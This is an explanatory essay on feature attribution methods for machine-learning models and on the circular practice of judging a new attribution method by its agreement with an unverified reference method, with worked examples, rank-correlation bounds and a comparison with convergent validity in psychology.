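# Grading one attribution method against another: circular evaluation in explanation research

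## What does an attribution method claim?

A feature attribution method explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) a score for its part in that output. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods over the past decade or so, and two methods often give different scores for the same output. Anyone proposing a new method therefore has to show that its scores are good, and one popular way has been to check that they resemble the scores of an older method. How much this resemblance supports the new method depends on what the scores mean.

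*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates attribution with a phrase from a film review, "a sometimes tedious film". Suppose a sentiment classifier rates the phrase as negative, and an attribution method returns 0.60 for "tedious", 0.20 for "sometimes", 0.10 for "film" and 0.05 for "a" (the numbers are invented). Software usually shows such scores as a heat map, with a stronger colour for a higher score.

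*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) formally defines an attribution for a network F, an input x and a baseline x′ as a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to the prediction F(x). The baseline is an input that represents "feature absent", such as a black image or a row of column averages. The definition is exact except for the word "contribution", whose meaning differs between methods.

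### The main families

The cheapest score is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes as feature i moves slightly from its present value. Multiplying it by the feature's value gives gradient × input:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, the product of a feature's gradient and its input value is the feature's whole term in the sum, so it is a natural choice of attribution. In a network, it can be badly wrong because the output may level off. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at the input x = 2. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is 0, and the product attributes none of the change to the model's only feature.

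Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, the correct value. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

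Leave-one-out needs no gradients at all. It removes one feature and records the change in the output:

LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline value)

With text, removal can simply mean deleting the word.

Leave-one-out measures a feature's effect only when all the others are present. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to share out the proceeds of a cooperative game, averages over the other situations too. Start from the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one by one, in random order. Each feature changes the output by some amount when its turn comes, and the average of that amount over all possible orders is its Shapley value:

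φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The exact calculation requires evaluating 2ⁿ sets, which is infeasible for most models with more than about 20 features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating the Shapley value. The exact Shapley value is the target quantity, which is what these methods are meant to compute, and the difference between it and a method's output is estimation error.

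Computing v(S) requires a rule for what the model's output is when a feature is "absent". One rule sets absent features to their baseline values. Lundberg and Lee instead average the output over the values that the absent features take in the data, given the ones that are present. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) show in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the two rules can give very different scores. In one of their examples, the model computes y² and never uses x, but unusual values of x and y occur together in the data, so the data-averaging version gives each feature a score of 11.25. They also fitted a linear model to real diabetes records. The model used only three of its ten features, but the data-averaging version gave the other seven non-zero scores as well. "The Shapley value" can therefore refer to several quantities; from here on it means the baseline version.

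LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented in *Why Should I Trust You?*, works by imitation. It makes many altered copies of the input with some features switched off, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple linear model g to the results:

minimise Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ

Each zᵢ is 1 if the copy keeps feature i and 0 if not. The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω penalizes complicated fits. The coefficients φᵢ are the scores. Lundberg and Lee proved that with one choice of weights and no penalty, this regression returns exactly the Shapley values. LIME's own weights are a rule of thumb and don't produce Shapley values.

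Attention weights have a different origin. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, builds its representation of each position in a text by averaging vectors from other positions, and the attention weights are the proportions in that average:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

where sᵢ is a learned measure of how well position i matches the position under construction. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The network computes them anyway, so using them as scores costs nothing. But a transformer has many layers, each with several sets of weights, so the user must pick one set or combine them somehow. And a weight fixes only how much of a vector goes into the mix at that point; what later layers do with the mix is another matter.

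### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing answer key

People tend to judge a heat map by whether it makes sense to them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) want to keep plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people, separate from faithfulness, or how accurately it represents what the model does. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation would make them doubt the wrong answers, but none of the highlighting would reflect how the model reached its output.

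Human judgement is therefore a poor standard for checking whether an explanation is faithful. Ju and colleagues trained a model on RACE, a collection of reading passages with multiple-choice questions, then gave it the passages and options with the questions blanked out. The model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases, mostly with a drop in confidence of less than 0.1. A person marking the important words would mark the question, but a faithful explanation of this model might often give the question very little weight, and would be marked down for it when compared with the person's choices. Jacovi and Goldberg write that if people understood the model, "interpretation would be unnecessary". Such comparisons are still common. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners,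 of whom 44.1% had compared explanations with expert knowledge and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it.

A developer who holds a network's weights can compute its output for any input but can't look up the true attribution scores, because no number among the weights gives the share of the output that belongs to "tedious". A linear model, f = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, has something very close to such a number: with a zero baseline, gradient × input, integrated gradients, leave-one-out and the Shapley value all give feature i the score wᵢxᵢ. The difficulty arises when features interact. For example, if f = x₁ · x₂ and both features equal 1, the output is 1, and removing either feature brings it down to 0. The function determines the output for every pair of inputs, but not how to divide that output between the features.

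Experiments do not easily fill the gap either. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish between problems caused by altering the data, by the model, and by the attribution method. They therefore turned to axioms, general properties that any good method should have.

### Measuring agreement

Scores from different methods rarely share a scale, so comparisons mostly use the order in which the methods rank the features. Suppose that two methods score the film review like this:

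| Word | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| tedious | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| sometimes | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| film | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| a | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Kendall's tau is the number of word pairs that both methods put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four words make six pairs, and the methods order five of them the same way and reverse one ("tedious" and "sometimes"), so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a word's two ranks and n is the number of words. Two words differ by one rank and the other two have the same rank under both methods, so rho is 1 − 12/60, or 0.80. Both coefficients run from −1 for exactly reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Top-k agreement is the fraction of the k highest-scoring features that the two methods share, which here is 0 for k = 1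 and 1 for k = 2.

The agreement between the same two lists is 0.67, 0.80, zero or perfect, depending on the measure. Tau and rho would have been the same if the methods had swapped "film" and "a" instead, although most users would care far less about that swap.

To adjust for ties, Kendall's tau-b subtracts the number of opposite-order pairs from the number of same-order pairs and divides the result by √((N − T₁)(N − T₂)). Here N is the total number of pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs that each method leaves tied.

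### One small model, several right answers

Consider a model with three features,

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4·x₃

at the input (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero for every feature. The output is 1.4, and at the baseline it is 0.

Under leave-one-out, setting x₁ to zero leaves the maximum at 1, because x₂ is still 1. The output does not change, so x₁ scores 0, and x₂ scores 0 for the same reason. Setting x₃ to zero lowers the output by 0.4, so the scores are (0, 0, 0.4).

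A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when the features are switched on in random order. In half of the orders, x₁ comes before x₂ and raises the maximum from 0 to 1. In the other half, x₂ has already raised it, so x₁ adds nothing. x₁ therefore averages 0.5, and by symmetry so does x₂. Feature x₃ always adds 0.4, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0.4).

Leave-one-out ranks x₃ first, and the Shapley value ranks it last. Both methods tie x₁ with x₂, and they order each of the other two pairs oppositely, so tau-b is (0 − 2)/√(2 × 2) = −1, the lowest possible value. Both attributions are calculated correctly. Deleting x₁ alone leaves the output unchanged, and the average effect of adding x₁ is 0.5.

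One might suspect the exact tie between x₁ and x₂ of causing all this. Lowering x₂ to 0.9 breaks the tie, and the methods still part ways:

| Method | Scores at (1, 1, 1) | Scores at (1, 0.9, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 0.4 | 0.1, 0, 0.4 |
| Shapley value | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.55, 0.45, 0.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 1, 0, 0.4 |
| Gradient × input | no gradient for x₁ and x₂ | 1, 0, 0.4 |

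At (1, 1, 1), the whole line from the baseline runs along the crease where the maximum has no gradient, so the entry for integrated gradients comes from smoothing the crease slightly. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that this is legitimate for networks with max functions. Leave-one-out, the Shapley value and integrated gradients each rank the three features differently at (1, 0.9, 1).

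LIME can give the same ranking as either the Shapley value or leave-one-out, depending on how it weights the copies. Suppose that each switched-off feature multiplies a copy's weight by a factor r between 0 and 1, and that the regression has no penalty. At (1, 1, 1), x₁ and x₂ then each score r/(1 + r), and x₃ scores its usual 0.4. These scores approach the Shapley values as r approaches 1 and the leave-one-out scores as r approaches 0. Features x₁ and x₂ rank above x₃ only when r is greater than 2/3, so the top-ranked feature depends on a setting that many users never change.

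Changing the baseline can also change the attributions within a single method. Sarpong and Commey (2026) give an example of what they call "disagreement without error" in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. For f = x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1), integrated gradients gives (½, ½) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0), where only x₂ differs from the input.

The axioms don't settle which method is better. Sundararajan and Najmi prove, under some technical conditions, that the baseline Shapley value is the only method with a certain five properties. They also prove that integrated gradients is the only method with another set of five, four of which are the same. The Shapley value's fifth property is that raising a feature should never lower its score if the model's output never falls as that feature rises. The fifth property for integrated gradients is that, when the output depends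 only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores should be proportional to the features' values. For example, the output of (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) is 216. Integrated gradients divides it 180 to 36, exactly five to one, and the Shapley value divides it 170 to 46. Both properties sound reasonable, and inspecting the model can't settle which to require, because that depends on what one wants the scores to express.

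"The correct attribution" for f at (1, 1, 1) is therefore undefined until somebody says what the scores claim. After that it can be perfectly definite. If the 0.5 for x₁ means that deleting x₁ alone would lower the output by 0.5, it is false. If it means the average effect over all orders of adding features, it is true. Papers often skip this step. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By that count 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, and only 11% contained any formal definition of what the explanation was meant to achieve. (On a hand-checked sample of 25 answers, the language model matched the researchers 88% of the time, so the figures are approximate, but the gap is wide.)

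When an attribution method comes without a stated claim to check, researchers may be tempted to compare its scores with another method's instead. They grade the new method, the candidate, by its similarity to a reference method whose own faithfulness nobody has shown. Ju and colleagues list this practice among their "logic traps", and argue that tests that delete features and observe how the output changes fall into the same trap.

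"Circular" is a convenient but loose label for the practice. Only sometimes is it strictly circular, with method A trusted because it agrees with method B, and B trusted because it agrees with A. More often, the reference method has no support of its own, or both methods rest on the same assumption, such as that a zero is a fair stand-in for an absent feature. Methods that share an assumption would agree even if it suited the model badly.

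## Where has one attribution method been used to grade another?

Comparing a new explanation method with an existing one is common enough to have its own category in a review of evaluation metrics. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,459 papers and kept the 362 that proposed a metric for explanation quality or a variant of one. It sorted the metrics into 41 groups. One group, "mutual coherence", contains 19 papers that test explanations against the output of another method that the researchers assume to be trustworthy. That is about 5% of the 362, but only six groups are larger, and the median group has five papers. The review counted papers that introduced a metric, so the number that have used this one is probably higher.

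In the online version of the catalogue, DFKI, the German research centre where the reviewers work, gives a breakdown. Five of the papers compared their scores with estimates of the Shapley value, one with occlusion (masking parts of an image), and five with other methods. Seven more compared several methods with one another and, according to the reviewers, took high agreement as a sign that the methods were converging on a reliable explanation. (One paper is on the list but in none of these categories.)

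Not all 19 are circular. Ancona and colleagues (2019), for instance, proposed a faster way to estimate Shapley values, and it makes sense to check those estimates against the actual values. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients to argue against using attention as an explanation.

The catalogue entry ends by warning that two methods may share biases or assumptions, so agreement between them is limited evidence that either is correct. Dembinsky and colleagues mistakenly credit this warning to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020), which does not discuss validating one method against another. Kumar and colleagues argue that the Shapley value is a poor general measure of a feature's importance. That is a problem for anyone who uses it as a reference,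 but it is a different objection. The warning is much closer to what Ju and colleagues say about logic traps.

Dembinsky and colleagues also classify mutual coherence mainly as a measure of plausibility and only partly as a measure of faithfulness, although the earliest paper on their list made a stronger claim for it.

### A single reference method

Grad-CAM is one of the best-known methods for explaining image classifiers. It weights each feature map in a late layer of the network by how strongly the score for a class responds to that map, then adds the maps into a coarse heat map. A variant called Guided Grad-CAM sharpens the heat map by multiplying it by the output of an older method, Guided Backpropagation.

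In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues wanted to show that their maps were faithful as well as easy to read. For this they needed a reference that was itself faithful, and they called occlusion an "obvious choice". Occlusion masks one patch of the image at a time and records how much the network's score changes, so it is leave-one-out with patches as the features. They then computed the rank correlation between each method's scores for the patches and the occlusion scores, averaged over 2,510 images:

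| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.168 |

From this they concluded that Grad-CAM's maps are "more faithful to the original model compared to all existing methods".

These are all weak correlations. If we read them as Kendall's tau, Guided Grad-CAM puts about 63% of the pairs of patches in the same order as occlusion does, and Guided Backpropagation about 58%. A random ordering would match 50% on average. With so many images, the difference between the two methods may well be real, but Guided Grad-CAM still orders more than a third of the pairs differently from occlusion. This result counts as a success for Grad-CAM only if we are very sure that occlusion is right, and in that case it would be simpler to use occlusion.

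The result does support the narrower claim that a method with a higher correlation is better at predicting which single patch would change the score most when masked, because occlusion scores measure the network's behaviour. To conclude that the method is more faithful in general, one has to assume that masking patches one at a time reveals what the network relies on. If a network can recognise a cat from either ear, occlusion gives both ears a score of zero, just as leave-one-out did with x₁ and x₂ in max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4·x₃, and a method that highlighted the ears would score lower as a result.

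A shorter paper from the same project, *Grad-CAM: Why did you say that?* (2016), reports both the correlation with occlusion and tests with people. Participants saw maps for images containing two kinds of object and had to say which one each map was for. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with Guided Backpropagation. These tests measured how well people could read the maps, while the evidence for faithfulness was the correlation.

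Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods Without Ground Truth*, used the Shapley value as their reference. Despite the title, they write that it "can be considered as the ground-truth". An image has far too many pixels to calculate the values exactly, so they estimated them by random sampling, with 1,000 samples for each small image in the CIFAR-10 dataset and 100 for each larger image from PASCAL VOC 2012. They used the average pixel value to represent an absent pixel.

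Estimates of this kind are noisy for any single pixel. Zhang and colleagues therefore took the set S of pixels that the candidate method scored highest (the top 10%, say) and compared only the averages over that set:

bias = (1/|S|) · | Σ_{i∈S} Aᵢ/‖A‖ − Σ_{i∈S} aᵢ/‖a‖ |

The aᵢ are the candidate's scores and the Aᵢ are the estimated Shapley values. Dividing each list by its length as a vector, ‖a‖ or ‖A‖, puts both on the same scale. The final figure is the average over many images, and lower is better. If the sampling errors of different pixels are independent, averaging over 1,000 pixels cuts their variance by a factor of 1,000, which is why the test needs so few samples.

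On VGG-16, a standard image network, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) had the lowest bias for the top 10% of pixels, at 0.0046. LRP passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to the Shapley value, came fifth of seven, at 0.0077. The paper presents results like this as evidence that its test does not favour methods based on the Shapley value. This reasonably answers a charge of favouritism, but leaves open whether the Shapley value is the right reference. The bias also means different things for the two methods. DeepSHAP is designed to estimate the Shapley value, so its bias is estimation error. LRP is not, so its bias combines any error of its own with a difference in definition.

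Another drawback of averaging is that the formula uses only the total score within S, so randomly shuffling a method's scores among those pixels would not change its mark. The choice of S can also reverse a method's ranking. On LeNet, a small network for CIFAR-10, LIME had the lowest bias of the seven methods for the top 10% of pixels and the highest for the top 90%. Zhang and colleagues think this is because LIME gives one score to a whole block of pixels, and a small picture has only a few blocks.

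### Several methods vouching for one another

The same paper includes a metric that needs no single reference. Zhang and colleagues call it "mutual verification" and compute it for two methods with scores a and b:

M = ‖ a/‖a‖ − b/‖b‖ ‖

This is the straight-line distance between the two lists of scores after rescaling each to length 1. It is 0 for identical maps and 2 for exactly opposite ones. Maps at right angles, which have nothing in common in this sense, are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. The paper uses this metric because methods with similar maps "are usually believed more reliable". It acknowledges more than once that explanations shared by several methods do not always reflect the truth about a network, and it cites an earlier finding by Adebayo and colleagues (2018) that some methods gave similar explanations that were all unreliable. Even so, it describes a low distance as "more convincing"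 verification and concludes that DeepSHAP, gradient × input and LRP verify one another better than the other methods do.

Their two metrics can be compared on VGG-16:

| Method | Bias against estimated Shapley values (top 10%) | Distance from LRP's map |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.0046 | 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.0056 | 1.53 |
| Gradient × input | 0.0066 | 1.26 |
| Gradient | 0.0076 | 1.46 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.0077 | 1.06 |
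| LIME | 0.0086 | 1.40 |

LRP and Guided Backpropagation have the lowest bias, but their maps are further apart than two unrelated maps would be. DeepSHAP's map is the closest to LRP's, but its bias is nearly the highest in the table. A reader who trusted mutual verification would therefore pick LRP and DeepSHAP as the reliable pair, rather than the LRP and Guided Backpropagation pair favored by the comparison with Shapley values.

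Zhang and colleagues measured the distances between the maps produced by five attribution methods on four residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. All 40 distances, ten per network, lie between 1.38 and 1.44, so no two methods' maps were more alike than unrelated maps would be. But on ResNet-50, a larger network of the same general design that they trained on PASCAL VOC, gradient × input and DeepSHAP were only 0.65 apart. Agreement between two methods evidently depends a great deal on the network and the data, so it is hard to see how it could validate either method in general.

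Other researchers have treated disagreement between methods as a sign of failure. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*, Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan trained a network to tell benign from malignant tumours in mammograms, and it classified 96% of 56 test images correctly. They then explained its outputs with LIME, SHAP and RISE. RISE covers the image with many random masks and averages them, giving more weight to masks that leave the network's output high. For each image, they took the pixels inside LIME's six most important segments and the same number of top pixels from each of the other two methods.

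Any two methods shared 20–30% of these pixels on average, and all three shared less than 10%. Rafferty and colleagues had used a setting that favoured agreement. They had tried between three and seven segments on other images, and chose six because agreement among all three methods first fell at seven. Two radiologists also rated the explanations of ten images from 0 to 3, where 3 meant full agreement with expert opinion, and gave none of them a 3. The researchers concluded that using these methods off the shelf is not feasible in medicine.

 

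That advice is sensible whichever method is at fault, since a doctor who gets three different maps has no way to choose among them. But the results are weaker evidence about faithfulness, because the three methods could differ without any being wrong, and the radiologists' ratings measure plausibility. Rafferty and colleagues say that high accuracy does not show that the network uses the right parts of the image, yet they count an explanation as poor when it highlights the background.

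### Judging a copy of the model

Attribution methods have also become a yardstick for things other than attributions. When a model is too opaque to inspect, or its owner will not give access to it, analysts sometimes train a simple, readable model to imitate it. The usual way to check such a surrogate is to count how often its predictions match the original's. Mariotti, Sivaprasad and Moral (2023), in *Beyond Prediction Similarity*, point out that a surrogate could make the same predictions for completely different reasons. Their metric, ShapGAP, compares the SHAP scores of the two models:

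ShapGAP = average over inputs x of ‖φ(f, x) − φ(g, x)‖

Here φ(f, x) is the list of SHAP scores for the original model f at input x, and φ(g, x) is the list for the surrogate g. The paper reports tests on healthcare and finance data and acknowledges that SHAP is a "proxy" for the models' reasoning.

If two models' Shapley values differ by more than estimation error, the models must behave differently somewhere, provided that the rule for absent features is the same. This is because Shapley values depend only on a model's outputs. A small gap is weaker evidence that the models behave alike. Suppose the original model is f = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4·x₃ and the surrogate is g = 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ + 0.4·x₃. At (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero, both output 1.4 and both have Shapley values of (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), so the gap is 0. But setting x₁ to zero leaves f at 1.4 and lowers g to 0.9. If the formula used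 leave-one-out instead of SHAP, the gap at this input would be 0.71.

Testing more inputs would expose this surrogate, because the two models' outputs differ at inputs such as (1, 0, 1). The example still shows that "the same reasoning" here means only that the models' SHAP attributions match. Dembinsky and colleagues list three papers that compare surrogates with their originals through explanations, and they classify the approach under faithfulness without reservation. They warn about shared assumptions only in the entry on mutual coherence, although a surrogate's grade depends just as much on the explanation method.

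### Why researchers do it

Researchers grade methods this way partly because they have no known correct explanations to compare against. Zhang and colleagues considered the main alternative, which is to build test images where the correct explanation seems clear. For example, an experimenter might paste an irrelevant object into a picture and expect its pixels to score zero. This assumes that the network ignores the object. If the network has wrongly learned to use the object, an accurate explanation will highlight it and fail the test. Zhang and colleagues rightly did not want to assume that a network makes inferences the way people do.

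Comparing two methods also requires no volunteers or specially labelled data, and it works on any network for which both methods can run. Selvaraju and colleagues had a further reason to choose occlusion, since each occlusion score records how the network responded when a patch was hidden.

Defenders of the Shapley value usually point to its axioms. Zhang and colleagues cite it as the only attribution with a certain set of desirable properties, and no other reference method in these studies has such a theorem. But the theorem is only as persuasive as those properties, and Kumar and colleagues dispute one of them, additivity, which requires that if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two. They quote game theorists who call this axiom "mathematically convenient" and less innocuous than the others.

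Kumar and colleagues show that without the additivity axiom, the remaining Shapley axioms would allow a method that divides the output equally among all the features that have any effect. This would be useless for a linear model, because a feature with a huge coefficient would score the same as one with a tiny coefficient. Additivity rules out this method, but the Shapley value itself divides the output equally for a product of independent features that average zero. If f = x₁ · x₂ and the input is (10, 0.1), the output is 1 and each feature scores 0.5, although one is a hundred times larger than the other. The equal split is defensible, since the output falls to zero if either feature is removed, but it doesn't show which feature has the unusually large value.

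They also show that the scores can depend on how many columns the table has. Suppose f = x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1), where x₁ and x₂ are again independent and average zero. Absent features take their average over the data given the features that are present. Each feature then scores ½. Now suppose the table also has a third column that copies x₂ and counts as a feature. The model's predictions stay the same, but x₁ now scores ⅔, and x₂ and its copy score ⅙ each. A candidate method graded against these values could gain or lose marks because of a redundant column.

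Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, likewise report that, for some models, exact SHAP scores mislead about which features have more influence. They want to keep the Shapley value and repair the scores by changing how it is applied to a model. Better estimation would not fix any of these problems, because a candidate method that matched the exact values perfectly would have them too.

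## How much does agreement with an unverified reference show?

The case for grading a candidate by its resemblance to a reference method is a short argument:

1. The candidate's scores agree with the reference's scores.
2. The reference's scores are faithful to the model.
3. So the candidate's scores are faithful to the model.

The first premise is easy to establish by computing a rank correlation. But it concerns only two lists of numbers, and it could hold even if neither had anything to do with the network. Only the second premise connects the conclusion to the model, and researchers usually assume it. The Grad-CAM team called occlusion an obvious choice, and Zhang and colleagues pointed to the axioms behind the Shapley value. Neither argument shows how faithful the reference is to a particular network.

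Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, call the practice "agreement as evaluation" and write that it implicitly assumes methods improve as they come closer to some ideal that nobody has observed. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, argues that the practice makes sense only if one of the methods is already nearly ideal, because otherwise there would be no reason to want a high correlation with it.

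A candidate that is fairly similar to a fairly faithful method is often not fairly faithful itself. A defender therefore can't assume that an imperfect reference is good enough.

### Fairly similar to something fairly good

Suppose that somebody has settled what the scores should express, so that there is a true list of scores T. Write r(A,R) for the correlation between the candidate A and the reference R, and r(R,T) for the correlation between the reference and the truth. The candidate's own correlation with the truth then lies in the range

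r(A,T) = r(A,R)·r(R,T) ± √[(1 − r(A,R)²)(1 − r(R,T)²)]

With r(A,R) = 0.8 and r(R,T) = 0.6, the bounds on r(A,T) are 0.48 ± √(0.36 × 0.64), or 0.48 ± 0.48. The candidate's correlation with the truth could therefore be anywhere from zero to an almost perfect 0.96.

The bound comes from geometry. Subtract the average from each list of scores and rescale the list to length 1, and it becomes an arrow whose correlation with another such arrow is the cosine of the angle between them. A correlation of 0.8 is an angle of about 37° and a correlation of 0.6 is about 53°. If the candidate lies on the far side of the reference from the truth, the angles add up to 90°, and the cosine of 90° is 0. If it lies on the same side as the truth, they subtract to 16°, and the cosine is 0.96. For the positions in between, Cook (2019), in *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive*, gives the formula from spherical trigonometry:

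cos c = cos a · cos b + sin a · sin b · cos γ

Here a is the angle from candidate to reference, b the angle from reference to truth, and c the angle from candidate to truth. The angle γ is between the direction from the reference to the candidate and the direction from the reference to the truth. Nobody knows γ without knowing T, so cos γ could be anything from −1 to 1, and substituting those extremes gives the bound. The bound holds for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and for Spearman's rho, which is the Pearson correlation of the ranks.

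Suppose the second column below shows the true order of importance of the words in "a sometimes tedious film". The reference swaps "tedious" with "sometimes" and "film" with "a".

| Word | True rank | Reference | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tedious | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| sometimes | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| film | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| a | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The reference has a rho of 0.6 with the truth. Each candidate differs from the reference by a single swap of neighbouring words, so each has a rho of 0.8 with it. But candidate 1's swap corrects one of the reference's mistakes, which raises its rho with the truth to 0.8, while candidate 2's swap adds a new mistake, which lowers its rho with the truth to 0. A researcher who saw only the last three columns would have no reason to prefer either candidate.

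The midpoint of the range, 0.48 in the example, is the product of the two known correlations. A contributor to *When is correlation transitive*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, warns that this product is a useful estimate of the third correlation only when nothing else is known about how the three quantities are related. With attribution methods, we usually also know how each method computes its scores. The bound guarantees a positive correlation with the truth only if r(A,R)² + r(R,T)² is greater than 1. If the two correlations are equal, each has to exceed about 0.71.

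Kendall's tau allows a narrower range because it counts pairs. Suppose no features tie. If the tau between the candidate and the reference is 0.8, they put 90% of pairs in the same order. If the tau between the reference and the true ranking is 0.6, the reference has 80% of pairs right. The candidate then has between 70% and 90% of pairs right, so its tau with the true ranking is between 0.4 and 0.8. A high enough tau between candidate and reference therefore supports the claim that the candidate is better than chance, but only if we know how good the reference is.

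Ranking two candidates against each other is harder. In the Grad-CAM study, if the correlations are taus, Guided Grad-CAM agrees with occlusion on 4.65% more of the pairs of patches than Guided Backpropagation does. If occlusion misorders some pairs, and Guided Grad-CAM repeats those mistakes while Guided Backpropagation avoids them, then correcting each pair takes one from Guided Grad-CAM's count and adds one to Guided Backpropagation's. The two methods could therefore change places if occlusion has more than about 2.3% of pairs wrong. That is the worst case, and the published order may well be right, but an error rate below 2.3% is very low to assume without checking.

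### When two methods are better than one

Agreement can still be good evidence. Suppose a model has ten input features, and one of them is truly the most important. Two methods each name that feature 60% of the time. If they name the same feature, how likely is it to be the right one?

How much agreement shows depends on how the two methods' errors are related. Suppose first that each method picks the right feature with probability 0.6, and that their errors are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong features. Both are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Both are wrong with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, but they pick the same wrong feature in only one-ninth of those cases, which has probability 0.018. They therefore agree with probability 0.378, and when they agree they are right about 95% of the time (0.36/0.378), compared with 60% for either method alone.

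If the methods always make the same mistakes, they always agree, and their shared answer is right 60% of the time, as often as either method alone. Between these extremes, suppose they behave as one method half the time and independently the other half. They are both right with probability ½ × 0.60 + ½ × 0.36 = 0.48, and agree on a wrong feature with probability ½ × 0.40 + ½ × 0.018 = 0.209. The chance of being right given agreement is 0.48/0.689, or about 70%.

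| Relation between errors | How often they agree | Chance that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 38% | 95% |
| Shared half the time | 69% | 70% |
| Always shared | 100% | 60% |

Although all these methods are equally accurate, the more often a pair agrees, the less evidence its agreement provides. High agreement between two methods may therefore mean that both are accurate or that both make the same mistakes. For instance, two methods that are each right 83% of the time and err independently would also be expected to agree 69% of the time, and their shared answers would be right more than 99% of the time. The agreement rate alone can't distinguish that pair from the pair in the middle row.

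It is also not enough for the two methods to make mistakes independently of each other. If the model's input contains one conspicuous wrong feature, such as a brightly coloured object in the background, and both methods choose it whenever they err, then they agree every time they are both wrong. If each method is right 60% of the time, the chance that an answer they agree on is right is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%.

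### Convergent validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before explanation research did. They cannot measure a person's honesty directly, so they compare one test of it with another. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, set out when such a comparison supports a test. They distinguish reliability, agreement between "maximally similar methods" of measuring the same trait, from validity, which is shown by agreement between maximally different methods. How independent two methods are is a matter of degree, so reliability and validity lie on a continuum.

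One of Campbell and Fiske's examples shows how badly similarity of method can mislead. In 1934, Kelley and Krey published data on schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive, measured both by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of different traits, such as honesty and courtesy, correlated at between 0.63 and 0.78, while the two methods' scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. Campbell and Fiske attribute this pattern to "method variance", the part of a score that comes from the measurement method rather than the trait.

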